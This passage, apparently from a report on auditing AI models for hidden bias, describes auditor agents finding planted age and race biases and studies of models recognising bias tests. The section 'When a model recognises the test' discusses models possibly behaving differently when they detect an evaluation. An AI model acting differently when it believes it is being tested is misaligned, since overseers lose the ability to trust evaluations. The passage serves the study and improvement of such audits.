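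Extra tools sometimes made the results worse. On one model with the age bias, the auditor scored 3.00 to 3.33 by noticing the preference for aggressive treatment. Wang and colleagues then added a tool that alters a model's internal activity to make its answers more honest, and the score fell to 1.00 every time. The altered model mentioned lithium in a case where the patient was taking a different drug, so the auditor concluded that the model associated bipolar disorder with lithium. It spent one whole attempt pursuing this idea and never tested age. On a model with the race bias, however, a tool that lists words linked to the model's internal activity raised the score from 3.44 to 4.44. The list included "Asians" and "minimal".

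The study may overstate how well the auditor would do in practice. The planted race and age biases changed the answer in at least 30% of cases, whereas many of the hiring gaps found in paired tests were 3 points or less. Every model in the audit had a planted bias, so the results also don't show how often the auditor would report bias in an unbiased model. A fixed procedure that varied each characteristic in turn would at least have prevented the lithium mistake.

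### When a model recognises the test

Even a thorough auditor could miss a bias if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked how often models recognise such tests in hiring, lending and medical triage. They showed five recent models earlier requests from these tests and asked what each was for. When a request contained identical applications under different names, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time when answering in their own words, and every time when choosing from a list of possible purposes.

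The researchers also disguised the test by giving the applicants different qualifications. When the models described these requests in their own words, only 2% of the descriptions mentioned a bias test. When the models chose from the list, they picked "bias test" for 70% of the disguised requests and for 74% of similar requests with no racial difference. Seeing the answer on the list had prompted them to choose it, so the 2% is probably closer to the truth.

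The models ranked identical applications as ties every time. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. A tie may therefore be the sensible answer when applicants have the same qualifications, rather than an attempt to hide a preference.

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) found larger racial gaps when the test was less obvious. Fourteen models divided $10,000 among people asking for help with rent, medical bills or education. The average racial gap was $36 when the requests differed only in the name and $121 when they also described different situations. To keep those situations from distorting the result, Lukk rotated the names so that each group appeared equally often with each situation. The models may have been more careful when the test was obvious. But identical requests also make an equal split the natural choice, which leaves less room for a slight preference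 to affect the amounts.

Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant racial gap in their own disguised rankings. When they reran Lukk's materials, the results were in the same direction as the original ones but too imprecise to confirm them. Models can clearly recognise an obvious bias test, but these results leave it much less certain that recognising the test hides racial bias.

There is some evidence that making a prompt look like a test affects the gender bias a model shows. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao, 2025) found that wording which made a prompt look more like a gender-bias test changed the proportions of gendered answers. But some of that wording also drew more attention to gender, which could have changed the answers even if the models did not recognise a test.

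Models' ability to recognise tests is itself hard to measure. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) compared test prompts with transcripts of ordinary use. How models ranked on this ability could depend on which model had produced the ordinary transcripts. A question that detected this recognition well in one model could do little better than chance in another.

Auditors can reduce the problem by using realistic documents, varying the applicants' qualifications, adding control cases that differ only in something irrelevant, and rotating the order of applicants. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, being listed first improved an applicant's position by 0.11 places, at least as much as any racial or gender difference they measured.

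An audit that finds no bias also needs to check that its test could have detected bias. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to their triage results. Their analysis measured an added gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. Their test could therefore rule out large differences in triage but not small ones.

Logged decisions provide another check, because they come from ordinary use. Suppose the 500 translated benefits cases showed no gap, but in the logs the chatbot recommended 90% of eligible English speakers and 66% of eligible Spanish speakers. The chatbot might have responded differently because the cases looked like a test, or real Spanish speakers might describe their circumstances differently from the translations. To investigate, the auditor could remove personal details from real messages and resubmit them as new requests.
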